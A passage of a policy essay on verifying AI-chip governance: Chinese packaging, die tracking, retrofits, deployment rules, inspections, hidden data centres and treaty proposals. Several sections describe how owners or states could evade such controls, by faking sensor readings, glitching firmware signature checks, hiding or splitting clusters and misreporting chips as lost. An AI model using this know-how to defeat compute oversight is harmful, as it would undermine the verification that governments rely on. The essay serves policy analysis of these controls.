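| Huatian | China | 5% | Malaysia | No |

The three Chinese firms together have about a quarter of this business, but the shares cover everything from phone chips to car parts and are a poor guide to who can build an accelerator. Tongfu has the closest foreign ties. It took over AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang in 2016, and AMD is still its largest customer. SJ Semiconductor, a smaller company that SMIC and JCET founded in 2014, may be more important for Chinese accelerators. It specialises in joining dies on interposers.

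Huawei's output is the best evidence of what Chinese packaging lines can do. Overseas plants were closed to Huawei, so it had to have its TSMC dies, up to 2.9 million of them, packaged in China. If Patel and colleagues were roughly right about how fast Huawei would use the dies, Chinese packagers have assembled at least several hundred thousand accelerators, and possibly more than a million.

Yield is harder to judge, because packaging houses rarely publish figures for this kind of work. It matters because one failed placement can spoil the whole package. An accelerator with two logic dies and eight stacks of memory needs ten successful placements. If each placement succeeds 99.5% of the time, 95% of the packages work. If the success rate per placement is 98%, the yield falls to 82%, and at 95% it falls to 60%.

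Even the worst of these yields would not have held Huawei back much. At a 60% yield, 2.9 million dies would make about 870,000 two-die accelerators, equivalent to about 520,000 H100s, which is still five times O'Gara and colleagues' example of a frontier training system. Poor packaging makes uncertified accelerators more expensive and wastes scarce memory, but yields would have to be far below 60% to keep the largest uncovered cluster small.

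The United States has tried to slow Chinese packaging by restricting exports of the tools. The export list that BIS amended in January 2025 includes equipment for etching through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that run through interposers and memory stacks. It also includes software for designing a package together with its dies, and exporting either to China requires a licence. However, the Chinese toolmaker AMEC sells etchers for the same job, and the wires on an interposer are coarse enough to make with lithography machines many generations old. Packaging is probably one of the easier steps for China to do itself. The supply of logic dies and memory is more likely to limit how many accelerators it makes.

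### When a certified foundry's dies go to an uncertified packager

Foundries commonly ship finished wafers to whichever packaging house the customer picks. If the mandate applies only to packaging and the customer chooses a house the mandate doesn't cover, the accelerator will have no governance feature, even though a certified foundry made the die. Huawei got its TSMC dies this way, and BIS regards it as a risk whenever a foundry does not control the final packaging.

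A large amount of computing power fits in a small shipment. About 80 dies of the Ascend's size fit on a wafer, and wafers travel in boxes of 25. An uncovered cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would take about 333,000 dies, assuming no losses, and these would fit in 167 boxes. Customs officers have little hope of finding those boxes among the world's chip shipments, so any control has to start at the foundry.

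The simplest control is to require certified foundries to ship dies only to listed packaging houses. A front company could then no longer have dies sent directly to an unknown packager, but a listed house could still pass some of them on or send them to a plant of its own that no inspector visits.

Under bare-die tracking, the foundry would give each die an identity, either as a mark on the wafer map or as a key in its fuses. The packager would report which dies it had received and which accelerator each went into, so dies that never turned up in an accelerator would show as missing. The regulator would learn of the theft only afterwards, though, when many dies could already be gone. Suppose TSMC had made Huawei's 2.9 million dies at a steady rate from January 2023 to October 2024. Even if tracking had raised the alarm within two months, Huawei would already have had dies for about 130,000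 accelerators, or nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents.

A return-of-dies rule would further tighten the tracking of dies. The packager would have to return every unused die, including broken ones, and the foundry would hold the next shipment until the previous one was accounted for. This would catch packagers who report good dies as scrap. It would also limit losses, because a customer who stole one shipment would not get another. Smaller shipments would lower that limit but slow an industry in which packaging is already a bottleneck. I expect foundries would resist this rule more than the other two.

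A lock on the logic die would be more effective than any of these measures, because stolen dies would not start without their security chips. For dies without a lock, combining listing with tracking looks like the practical minimum.

### When the whole chain is Chinese

None of these controls affects an accelerator whose logic die comes from SMIC and whose packager is also Chinese. Leaving that packager off an approved list cuts it off from foreign dies, which it does not need for this work. Tracking would require SMIC to report what it ships and to whom. A return rule works only if the foundry wants to know where its dies went, and SMIC has no reason to find out.

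The limited leverage over Chinese packagers comes from their foreign business. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have plants in South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, where the host governments could require inspections. They also have customers, such as AMD, that could take their orders elsewhere. A mandate could offer certification to those plants only if the parent company packaged no uncertified accelerators in China. Tongfu in particular would have a lot to lose by refusing.

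Beijing could respond by giving the accelerator work to a company with less to lose, such as SJ Semiconductor. That company has been on the US Entity List since December 2020, so the threat of exclusion would have little effect on it.

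## The case for boards, servers and data centres

An accelerator that SMIC fabricates and SJ Semiconductor packages still needs a board, a server and a data centre with a large power supply. People who want to regulate these later stages accept that some factories will never join a mandate. They propose that technicians add a checking device to finished accelerators, and that governments impose a deployment rule barring data centres from running any accelerator without the governance feature, whoever made it.

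The biggest advantage of both measures is that they can reach chips already in use. On Petrie and Aarne's figures, accelerators with a feature on the logic die would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If fitting the devices takes half an hour per server, 40 technicians could finish in about four weeks. Manufacturing the devices and getting permission to install them would probably take much longer.

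A deployment rule also moves the burden of proof from the foundry to the operator. TSMC had to work out what Sophgo's dies were for, and failed. Under a deployment rule, the operator has to show that every accelerator in the building has a working feature. An Ascend without one fails whether its die came from SMIC or from TSMC through a front company, so the regulator doesn't need to find out which.

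### Retrofitting an accelerator

The simplest retrofit is to plug a guarantee processor into a spare PCIe slot, a standard server connector for extra parts such as drives. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in Nvidia's 72-package rack has eight drive slots, some of which may be empty. A technician would install the processor, record which accelerators it sits beside, and set it to read their high-bandwidth memory directly, as Nvidia already allows other companies' devices to do. The processor could then compare the memory's contents with the work the developer had declared.

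However, the data would pass through several other components, and a skilled owner might alter one of them to send false readings. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's work from outsiders, also blocked direct reads when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025.

The second option is to replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. A card with a guarantee processor could observe all the traffic passing through it, read the accelerators' memory and block connections that break the rules. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card handles 800 gigabits a second and already has programmable processors and encryption hardware. Amazon fits its own cards to its 72-package Nvidia racks, so the swap is practical. But accelerators inside one of these racks also exchange data over links that bypass the card. The card would therefore reveal more about a training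 run across many racks than about a job that fits in one.

A technician could instead replace the management controller, a small computer that operators use to monitor and restart a server. Many newer servers have it on a removable module, so the motherboard can stay in place. The controller already measures the board's power use, and could perhaps read the accelerators' memory too. It is the easiest of these parts to replace, because the accelerators' speed hardly depends on it. But training data does not pass through the controller, so an owner could fake its readings more easily than a network card's.

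Power readings from a separate sensor are harder to fake, because the owner would have to alter the hardware. An early flexHEG prototype uses detailed power measurements for this reason. Such measurements can help show what kind of work an accelerator is doing, but they do not reveal the model.

### Why an added part is easier to detach

An owner can remove an added part with a screwdriver, but removing a circuit from the logic die requires editing the silicon. The accelerator will compute just as well with the spare slot empty or the original network card back in place.

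New firmware could make this harder, for example by making the accelerator stop unless it regularly receives authorisation. Chips with Secure Boot accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so Nvidia would have to cooperate, as would Huawei for its Ascends. Even then, an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes get past the signature check by disturbing the voltage during the check.

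After installing the guarantee processor, the technician therefore finishes the retrofit by sealing the board, the tray or the whole rack in an enclosure so that nobody can reach the parts inside. If all data has to leave through the approved network card, an owner who wants to use a different card has to break the seal.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne think nuclear inspectors' seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt. A skilled attacker can defeat some seals, but doing so unnoticed on thousands of boards would be difficult. A tamper-responsive enclosure, like the one in the flexHEG proposal, also destroys its keys when someone breaks in. One version puts a conductive mesh in the wall and derives a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery,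 but generating the key can take seconds, and a fast attack might need only milliseconds.

Strong enclosures have been built for small devices. In April 2025, four processors for handling cryptographic keys, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. An enclosure for accelerators would have to let out far more heat and let technicians replace failed parts, and a state would try much harder to open it.

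Some measures need no new electronics. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 accelerators have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else, which is enough to answer users' questions but too slow for a large training run. This would work with Ascend chips as well as Nvidia ones, and could start as soon as the operator let inspectors in.

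### How a deployment rule would work

The first requirement is a register in which any operator above a certain size would declare where its data centres are, how much power they use and which accelerators they hold. Malaysia is moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

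The size limit should probably be low. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a limit of 5 megawatts would cover sites with more than about 3,300 of them. It would also cover many data centres with no accelerators, which could file a one-page declaration.

The regulator would then publish a list of approved accelerators and ban registered sites from installing or running any others. It would have to decide which chips count, including whether to cover gaming cards. Operators could keep older accelerators if they retrofitted them by a set date. Inspectors would compare the register with the equipment on site.

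Governments can also put pressure on operators through the organisations those operators depend on. A utility could refuse to connect a large site until it had registered. Banks could make approved accelerators a condition of their loans, and large customers could write the same condition into cloud contracts. Public agencies could refuse to buy computing from anyone who broke the rule. Insurers could exclude unlisted hardware, though none seems to have done so yet.

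### What Washington has told data centres

The nearest American precedent for banning a particular accelerator is a three-page document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, finance, store, use or service an item if they know that someone has violated export law in connection with it. The guidance, dated 13 May 2025, applies this to advanced Chinese AI chips and names three: Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It warns that "the use of such PRC advanced-computing ICs risks violating U.S. export controls". (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips.)

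The warning applies to companies abroad as well as in the United States, and the possible penalties include prison. The only stated exception is for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse or test it. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance, or to have publicly punished anyone for running an Ascend chip. There is little evidence on whether the guidance leads companies to avoid these chips.

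Unlike a deployment rule, the guidance is based on how a chip was made. BIS objects to an Ascend because the chip's designers or manufacturers probably used American technology without a licence, so adding a governance feature would not make it legal to use. If a Chinese company designed a chip with Chinese software and fabricated it on Chinese machines, BIS would have a much weaker claim over a data centre in Brazil, for example, that installed it.

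The November 2026 rule on remote access is a better guide to how a data-centre rule might work. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre can supply Chinese companies with up to 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, before the rule applies. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.

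In May 2026 BIS said that legitimate operators could, for the time being, keep using chips they had already installed, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*. Under the November rule, operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS now also expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, and to treat a refusal to share this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

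Lenders and suppliers reacted within days. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-east Asia. This is good evidence that financial pressure can work before any inspection, at least when an operator needs foreign loans and American chips. It is weaker evidence of lasting compliance. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* cites sources saying the three companies were waiting to see how aggressively Washington would enforce the rule before deciding how much spending to move.

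Washington has also given up a useful tool, its closest equivalent to a register of trusted sites. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which let BIS approve data centres in advance.

### China's limits on foreign chips

Beijing has reportedly gone further than Washington in telling data centres what to install. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding may use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators told projects less than 30% complete to "remove all installed foreign chips" or cancel planned orders. They would decide case by case on projects further along.

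The quoted words come from Reuters, since the Chinese government has not published the order. The sources did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces, and did not say which agency had issued it. The order could affect a large part of the industry, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money.

The evidence of compliance is mixed. One source described a project in a north-western province that went on hold because it had planned to use Nvidia chips. But Baptista's *China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* describes a Reuters review of Chinese projects that still specified Nvidia hardware in 2026. In July a consortium led by a subsidiary of a state-owned builder won a contract for a computing centre in Gansu, where the plan is to install about 3,072 Nvidia processors. A government prospectus in Jilin, from April, includes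 both H100s and Chinese chips.

The order probably has exceptions, covers only some provinces, or is enforced unevenly, since it would be odd for a provincial government to advertise a project with H100s under a strict nationwide ban. These projects do not prove that anyone is breaking the order, because a state-owned builder can work on a privately funded site and the documents do not establish that the Gansu processors ever arrived. Nvidia's sales cannot show how the order is being applied, because the company already put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero when the order became known.

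Beijing's later plans are similar, though they allow some flexibility. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the government was drafting a five-year plan for a national network of data centres running on 80% domestic technology.

The Chinese order shows that a government can make data centres remove installed hardware. But the order would work against a manufacturing mandate if Nvidia's chips carried the governance feature and Huawei's did not, because Chinese data centres that followed it would replace certified accelerators with uncertified ones.

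### What 300 checks can establish

Inspectors do not have to test every accelerator in a data centre. Suppose a hall holds 100,000 accelerators and 1% of them lack the feature. If inspectors test 300 at random, the chance that all of them pass is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one without the feature. If they return and test a new random sample of 300, the chance of missing the problem both times falls to about 0.24%.

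The number of checks inspectors need depends mostly on the share of accelerators without the feature, and hardly at all on the size of the hall. For a 95% chance of finding one, they need roughly three divided by that share. If only 0.1% lack the feature, they need about 3,000 checks, and 300 would have just a 26% chance of finding one. Missing so small a share is not a serious weakness, because 0.1% of the hall is only 100 accelerators, far too few to train a frontier model.

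The calculation depends on a random sample. Inspectors should pick positions on the floor, not serial numbers from the register, since an operator would be unlikely to register an accelerator it was trying to hide. They should also disconnect each server from the network before testing it. Otherwise an uncertified accelerator could forward the inspector's challenge to a certified one in the next rack and return that chip's answer. If each check takes 15 minutes, two inspectors could do 300 in about a week.

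None of this helps with a hall that inspectors do not know about. A country might have ten declared halls, each with 100,000 certified accelerators, and one undeclared hall with 100,000 uncertified ones. About 9% of its accelerators would then lack the feature. If inspectors could sample from all eleven halls, 300 checks would almost certainly find one. But they can sample only from the ten declared halls, where they would find none even if they tested all million accelerators.

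### Finding an undeclared data centre

A hall with 100,000 H100s would use about 150 megawatts. It would need a substation, a large cooling plant and a steady supply of equipment, all of which leave traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines how other countries might spot these traces without permission to visit.

Commercial satellites can resolve details less than a metre across, enough to identify specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. Infrared images can show the heat from a data centre even if it looks like a warehouse. Intelligence agencies could also obtain electricity grid data and use a site's power consumption to estimate how much computation it performs.

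Wasil and colleagues also describe ways to avoid detection. A government could build the hall underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. It could also put the hall inside a power station, which already gives off plenty of heat and can supply electricity without the public grid. They warn that rough power measurements may reveal only large violations. High power use alone is also poor evidence of a data centre, since a big aluminium smelter can use several times as much power as this hall.

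Splitting the cluster would make it even harder to find. Scher and Thiergart worry that better distributed training methods will let many sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, train one large model together. Twenty such sites would match the single hall, but each would use only about 7.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Training across them would be slower and more awkward, though a government trying to hide a project might accept that.

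Nobody seems to have published a test of how often these methods find a hidden data centre. A foreign intelligence agency would probably notice one very large site eventually, especially during construction, when trucks and power lines are hard to hide. Twenty small sites could plausibly stay hidden for years. Insiders may be a better source than satellites for finding small sites, and Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards and legal protection for people who report violations.

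Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring should concentrate on tracking chips, because covert data centres may be too hard to detect. Inspectors would record accelerators when they leave the factory, then look for any that fail to arrive at a declared site. This is sensible advice, but it brings back the problem that a deployment rule was supposed to avoid, because accelerators from a plant outside the mandate are never counted and inspectors cannot notice that they are missing. Customs records do not help either, and Wasil and colleagues list local chip manufacture as one way around them. Inspectors could find a hidden Chinese data centre by tracking chips only if they had access to SMIC's production records and SMIC had no undeclared plant.

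### Where no government enforces the rule

A deployment rule works only in countries that enforce it. The United States and its allies could keep all of Huawei's Ascend accelerators out of their own data centres. This would be worth doing, because it would stop companies there from using uncertified accelerators to avoid oversight and make it harder for Huawei to sell them abroad. But a ban in Virginia or Malaysia would not reduce the size of the cluster Huawei could build in China.

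The same is true of retrofitting. A guarantee processor might work beside an Ascend as well as beside an Nvidia chip, and Petrie and Aarne think retrofits could be especially useful in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest accelerators. But technicians would need access to the data centres. In China, Beijing decides whether they get it, and it has so far used its power over data centres to favour the accelerators that a mandate would not cover.

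## The case that full coverage needs the consent of every chipmaking country

A government that can keep technicians out of its data centres can also keep inspectors out of its chip plants, so moving the mandate from the foundry to the packaging house or the data centre does not remove the need for its consent. Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, even though they helped to develop the flexHEG proposal and want governments to use it.

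A chip with a guarantee processor can reject new rules unless several governments have signed them, so no government can loosen the rules alone. But no similar safeguard ensures that new chips include the processor. A country with its own chip industry could start leaving it out at any time, so Aarne and Petrie expect that governments will have to keep renegotiating which chips must carry it.

They think a country would leave such an agreement gradually, because it would first need to make enough new chips, and that other governments would therefore have time to react. But that time could be short. Suppose SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies, an eighth of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027. If each wafer held 80 dies and half of them worked, that would be enough for 200,000 two-die accelerators a month, or 120,000 H100-equivalents, provided there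 was enough memory for them. The first wafers would take months to finish, but after that SMIC could supply a frontier-sized cluster every month.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could spread the supply chain so that no bloc could make accelerators alone. They point out that no country now has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. But Huawei does not need frontier chips to build a large cluster, and China would have to agree to stay dependent on foreign plants, a dependence its chip policy is meant to end.

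### A register of chips, plants and machines

Aarne and Petrie propose an international body to check that members keep their promises. It would register five kinds of item and send inspectors on random visits.

| Registered item | What inspectors would look for |
|---|---|
| Chips with the feature | The registered owner still has them, and nobody has tampered with them |
| AI chips without the feature | The registered owner still has them, and they are not part of a powerful unregistered cluster |
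| Data centres | No unregistered AI clusters |
| Chip plants | No production line is making unregistered AI chips |
| Chipmaking machines | Each machine is at its registered plant, on its registered line |

The plants and machines matter most for coverage, because inspectors who know where the important machines are can ask what each has been making. The list has no separate entry for packaging houses, which is a weakness if the governance feature is a part that a packager adds.

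Plants that make the guarantee processor would face stricter oversight. Their machines could stay locked to the approved design unless the international body authorised another. Each major bloc would keep someone on site, and a different organisation would test the finished chips. Inspectors would examine about one finished device in a thousand in detail. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one of them.

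Officials would need to compile a census of older chips from chipmakers' sales records and any government registers. They could then recall some to add the feature and keep the rest under inspection. Aarne and Petrie expect most of the older chips to be easy to find, because a few multinational companies own the vast majority and keep them in large data centres. They are less confident about governments, which could order companies to falsify their records.

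The goal of the census is to reduce uncounted computing power to about the level available from other minor sources, such as gaming cards. Even a very good census might not be enough if one government held all the uncounted computing power.

A government could also report chips as lost and move them to a secret site. If the chips have the feature, the remedy is to refuse to renew their licences, but this is not possible for older chips or uncertified Ascends.

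### How rivals could trust the same feature

Neither the United States nor China would accept a guarantee processor that the other could secretly control. Publishing the design would help, and Aarne and Petrie suggest open-source security chips such as OpenTitan as a possible basis. But reviewers can miss a deliberate weakness in a published design. Cryptographers have long suspected the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, of weakening two public encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that engineers from both sides could design the most sensitive parts together, justifying every choice to each other. They think joint design matters most for the enclosure, because mathematical proof is less useful for physical defences than for software.

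If the two sides could not work together, each could make its own processor to a shared specification. Every accelerator would contain both processors. They would check the same traffic, and the accelerator would lock if their answers differed. A backdoor in the American processor could not get a forbidden training run approved, because the Chinese processor would still reject it. Other countries could trust the pair as long as the two sides did not collude. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the security cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price would be bearable.

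This protects better against false approvals than against sabotage. A hidden trigger that made one processor give wrong answers would lock the rival's accelerators, perhaps during a crisis. The circuit that compares the answers also needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one enclosure inside another, each built by a different bloc.

The two blocs could also build enclosures for each other's chips. American engineers would have a strong incentive to make the enclosure around an Ascend hard to open, as would Chinese engineers working on enclosures for Nvidia's chips. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because the maker could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other side's chips.

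None of these measures is ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate plant inspections as closer to ready than on-chip mechanisms. They rate verifying that a plant has shut down as closer still, since much of it can be done with satellites and electricity monitoring. One of their plans is therefore a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rivals could check the halt without studying each other's designs, but they would give up all the benefits of new chips.

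### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty that could start without any governance feature. They want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and relies on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

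Within 120 days, each member would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors could monitor. Smaller groups could stay where they were, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. Members would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

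Chipmaking countries would have to accept monitoring of logic die and high-bandwidth memory production, packaging, testing and assembly. Monitoring would also track each new chip to a declared site. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. SMIC would therefore have to let inspectors in or give up Ascend production. For TSMC, Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement by which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty.

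Countries that stayed out would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. Members would need authorisation even to sell them ordinary chips made on 28-nanometre or newer processes, though these countries could still rent monitored computing power. If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. These threats might deter a small country but are much less credible against China, which has nuclear weapons and its own chip plants. The draft sensibly makes China a founding member.

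The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. This could make joining acceptable to Beijing, but it would also weaken enforcement, because inspectors would need the council's approval to visit a suspected undeclared site. China could block a visit to a hidden SMIC plant, and the United States could block one to a secret American data centre. Each country could still rely on its own intelligence agencies, and a veto would look suspicious.

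The exit terms are also hard to enforce. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. A government leaving to make uncertified accelerators would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What China would gain and lose

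The MIRI draft would give China both a veto over the world's AI rules and inspectors in American data centres. Members could sell one another AI chips with a presumption of approval, so Chinese companies could probably buy far better accelerators than SMIC can make. Certification could also protect the foreign business of Chinese packagers such as Tongfu.

The draft restricts chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. Every transfer of these machines would need the council's consensus, so the United States could keep denying SMIC the lithography equipment it most wants. China might therefore never learn to make the better chips that the draft would let it buy.

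China would also have to disclose a register of SMIC's machines and production lines, which would show American officials how much SMIC can make and which foreign equipment it depends on. If the agreement collapsed, they could use that information to tighten export controls. Certification would also add a feature that foreigners helped design to accelerators that Beijing is promoting because foreigners cannot cut them off. A feature that only reported usage would be easier for Beijing to accept than one that could stop a chip.

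Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to judge whether two rivals would keep such an agreement. Let W be how much a government values winning the AI race, where keeping the present balance of power is worth 1. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first government to cheat wins. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. A government then gains from cheating only if W × (1 − d) × p is greater than 1.

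With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, a government would need a better than 74% chance of winning to be tempted. If it valued winning at 2, a 56% chance would be enough. Fast detection matters because it keeps p, the chance of winning, close to 50%. A plant that made uncertified accelerators unnoticed for a year would raise p.

The same formula can show who would want to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would score 1.08 outside the agreement, so it would stay out unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or received concessions. A rival with a 20% chance would score only 0.27. If China is behind, the United States may therefore be harder to persuade than China.

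This is a useful correction to the assumption that China is the only obstacle, but the figures are guesses. Aarne and Petrie admit that governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI, and that this preference can make racing more attractive than it is in their model. They base the 10% on a survey of machine-learning researchers, not on what either government believes. They also cite the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in 2023, as one sign of international agreement that people should not lose control of AI, but such agreement falls far short of an offer to open SMIC.

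In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, which at least gives them a place to discuss such terms. Agreeing to talk does not commit either government to admitting inspectors, and a shared register of chip plants would require much more trust than talking does.

### Starting without everyone

Critics can fairly say that this position assumes the hardest step. If China and the United States trusted each other enough to inspect each other's chip plants, they might have much less need for the feature. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter terms later.

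In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) also argues for starting with partial coverage. The Montreal Protocol gave countries years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and Gomes thinks the feature could be phased in gradually too, with only new accelerators needing it at first.

This is a good answer for old chips, but it assumes every manufacturer takes part. Gomes says adoption is the main obstacle, but the companies he says need persuading are Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD. As long as SMIC doesn't take part, it can keep adding uncertified accelerators, and Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share.

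A partial system could still make later agreement easier. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if chips with guarantee processors were scarce, developers could use them only to run safety tests on finished models, with results that other countries could verify. The two governments could test the paired processors this way on a few hundred accelerators, without opening SMIC's production lines. They would learn whether the design worked and whether their engineers could cooperate. Meanwhile, SMIC could keep making accelerators without the feature.

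## The case that a mandate moves buyers to chips outside it

Opponents of a mandate expect it to bring new customers to accelerators made by SMIC. A buyer who fears that a foreign government could track a chip or switch it off may choose one without the mandated feature. Certified plants then lose a sale, and Huawei gains money to develop its next accelerator.

Nvidia makes the security argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Hackers could learn to use the switch. Nvidia expects such controls to "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

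The main precedent for this argument is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt calls while still letting the government decrypt them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the government's access feature a year later, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center also argues that extra parts and processing would slow American accelerators slightly and that buyers would worry about privacy and control of their data, so countries "may begin turning to alternative suppliers, including Chinese firms".

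Some critics object more to the government's involvement than to tracking. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to check where chips are, but argues that a mandate would make American AI technology look as if Washington controlled it. The chip industry's trade association warns of damage to "global trust in American semiconductor technologies" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026).

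The Clipper chip is reasonable evidence about security risks but weaker evidence about sales, because phone makers could easily do without it. Buyers of accelerators have fewer good alternatives. If a Huawei 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 and costs the same, the feature would have to cut the H100's value to a buyer by more than 40% to make the 910C the better purchase. A small loss of speed would not be enough. A government that expects a confrontation with Washington might well discount the H100 that much, at least if the chip could stop working during the confrontation. A location check should put off far fewer buyers than a licence.

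### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that officials demanded an explanation of the chip's "backdoor safety risks". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that they also asked for supporting documents. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain any back door.

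The critics' best evidence is probably that the Chip Security Act, while still only a proposal, gave Beijing grounds to question an American chip.

Nvidia's business in China did collapse. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a Bernstein estimate that Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2024. It also cites a later statement by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the company's share had fallen to zero. But the US government had banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, and the Chinese government was telling companies to buy Chinese ones. Either policy could have eliminated most of Nvidia's sales there even if buyers had no fear of monitoring.

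Nvidia's explanation supports this. In October 2026 a spokesperson blamed American export controls and "China's own limit on US imports" for holding back American firms, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The comments were about workstation and gaming chips, but the spokesperson didn't mention monitoring, even though Nvidia was campaigning against a mandate and had strong reason to.

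Chinese companies have also kept trying to buy from Nvidia. The same report describes orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a less powerful card that export rules still allow. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, twice what Nvidia reportedly expected to make for the whole world in 2027. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that a server with eight H200s, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory, cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

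These buyers knew about the H20 accusation and were not much deterred. But they were desperate for computing power, and no law had put a governance feature in the chips they ordered. Their orders are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if offered a chip that the US government could really switch off.

Beijing's behaviour is harder to interpret, because fear of remote shutdown and fear of another export ban would both give it reason to avoid American chips. But its preference for Chinese suppliers is older than the H20 dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as Chinese ones become more capable. The dispute probably gave Beijing a better justification for avoiding American chips, which it already wanted to do.

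### Huawei's customers abroad

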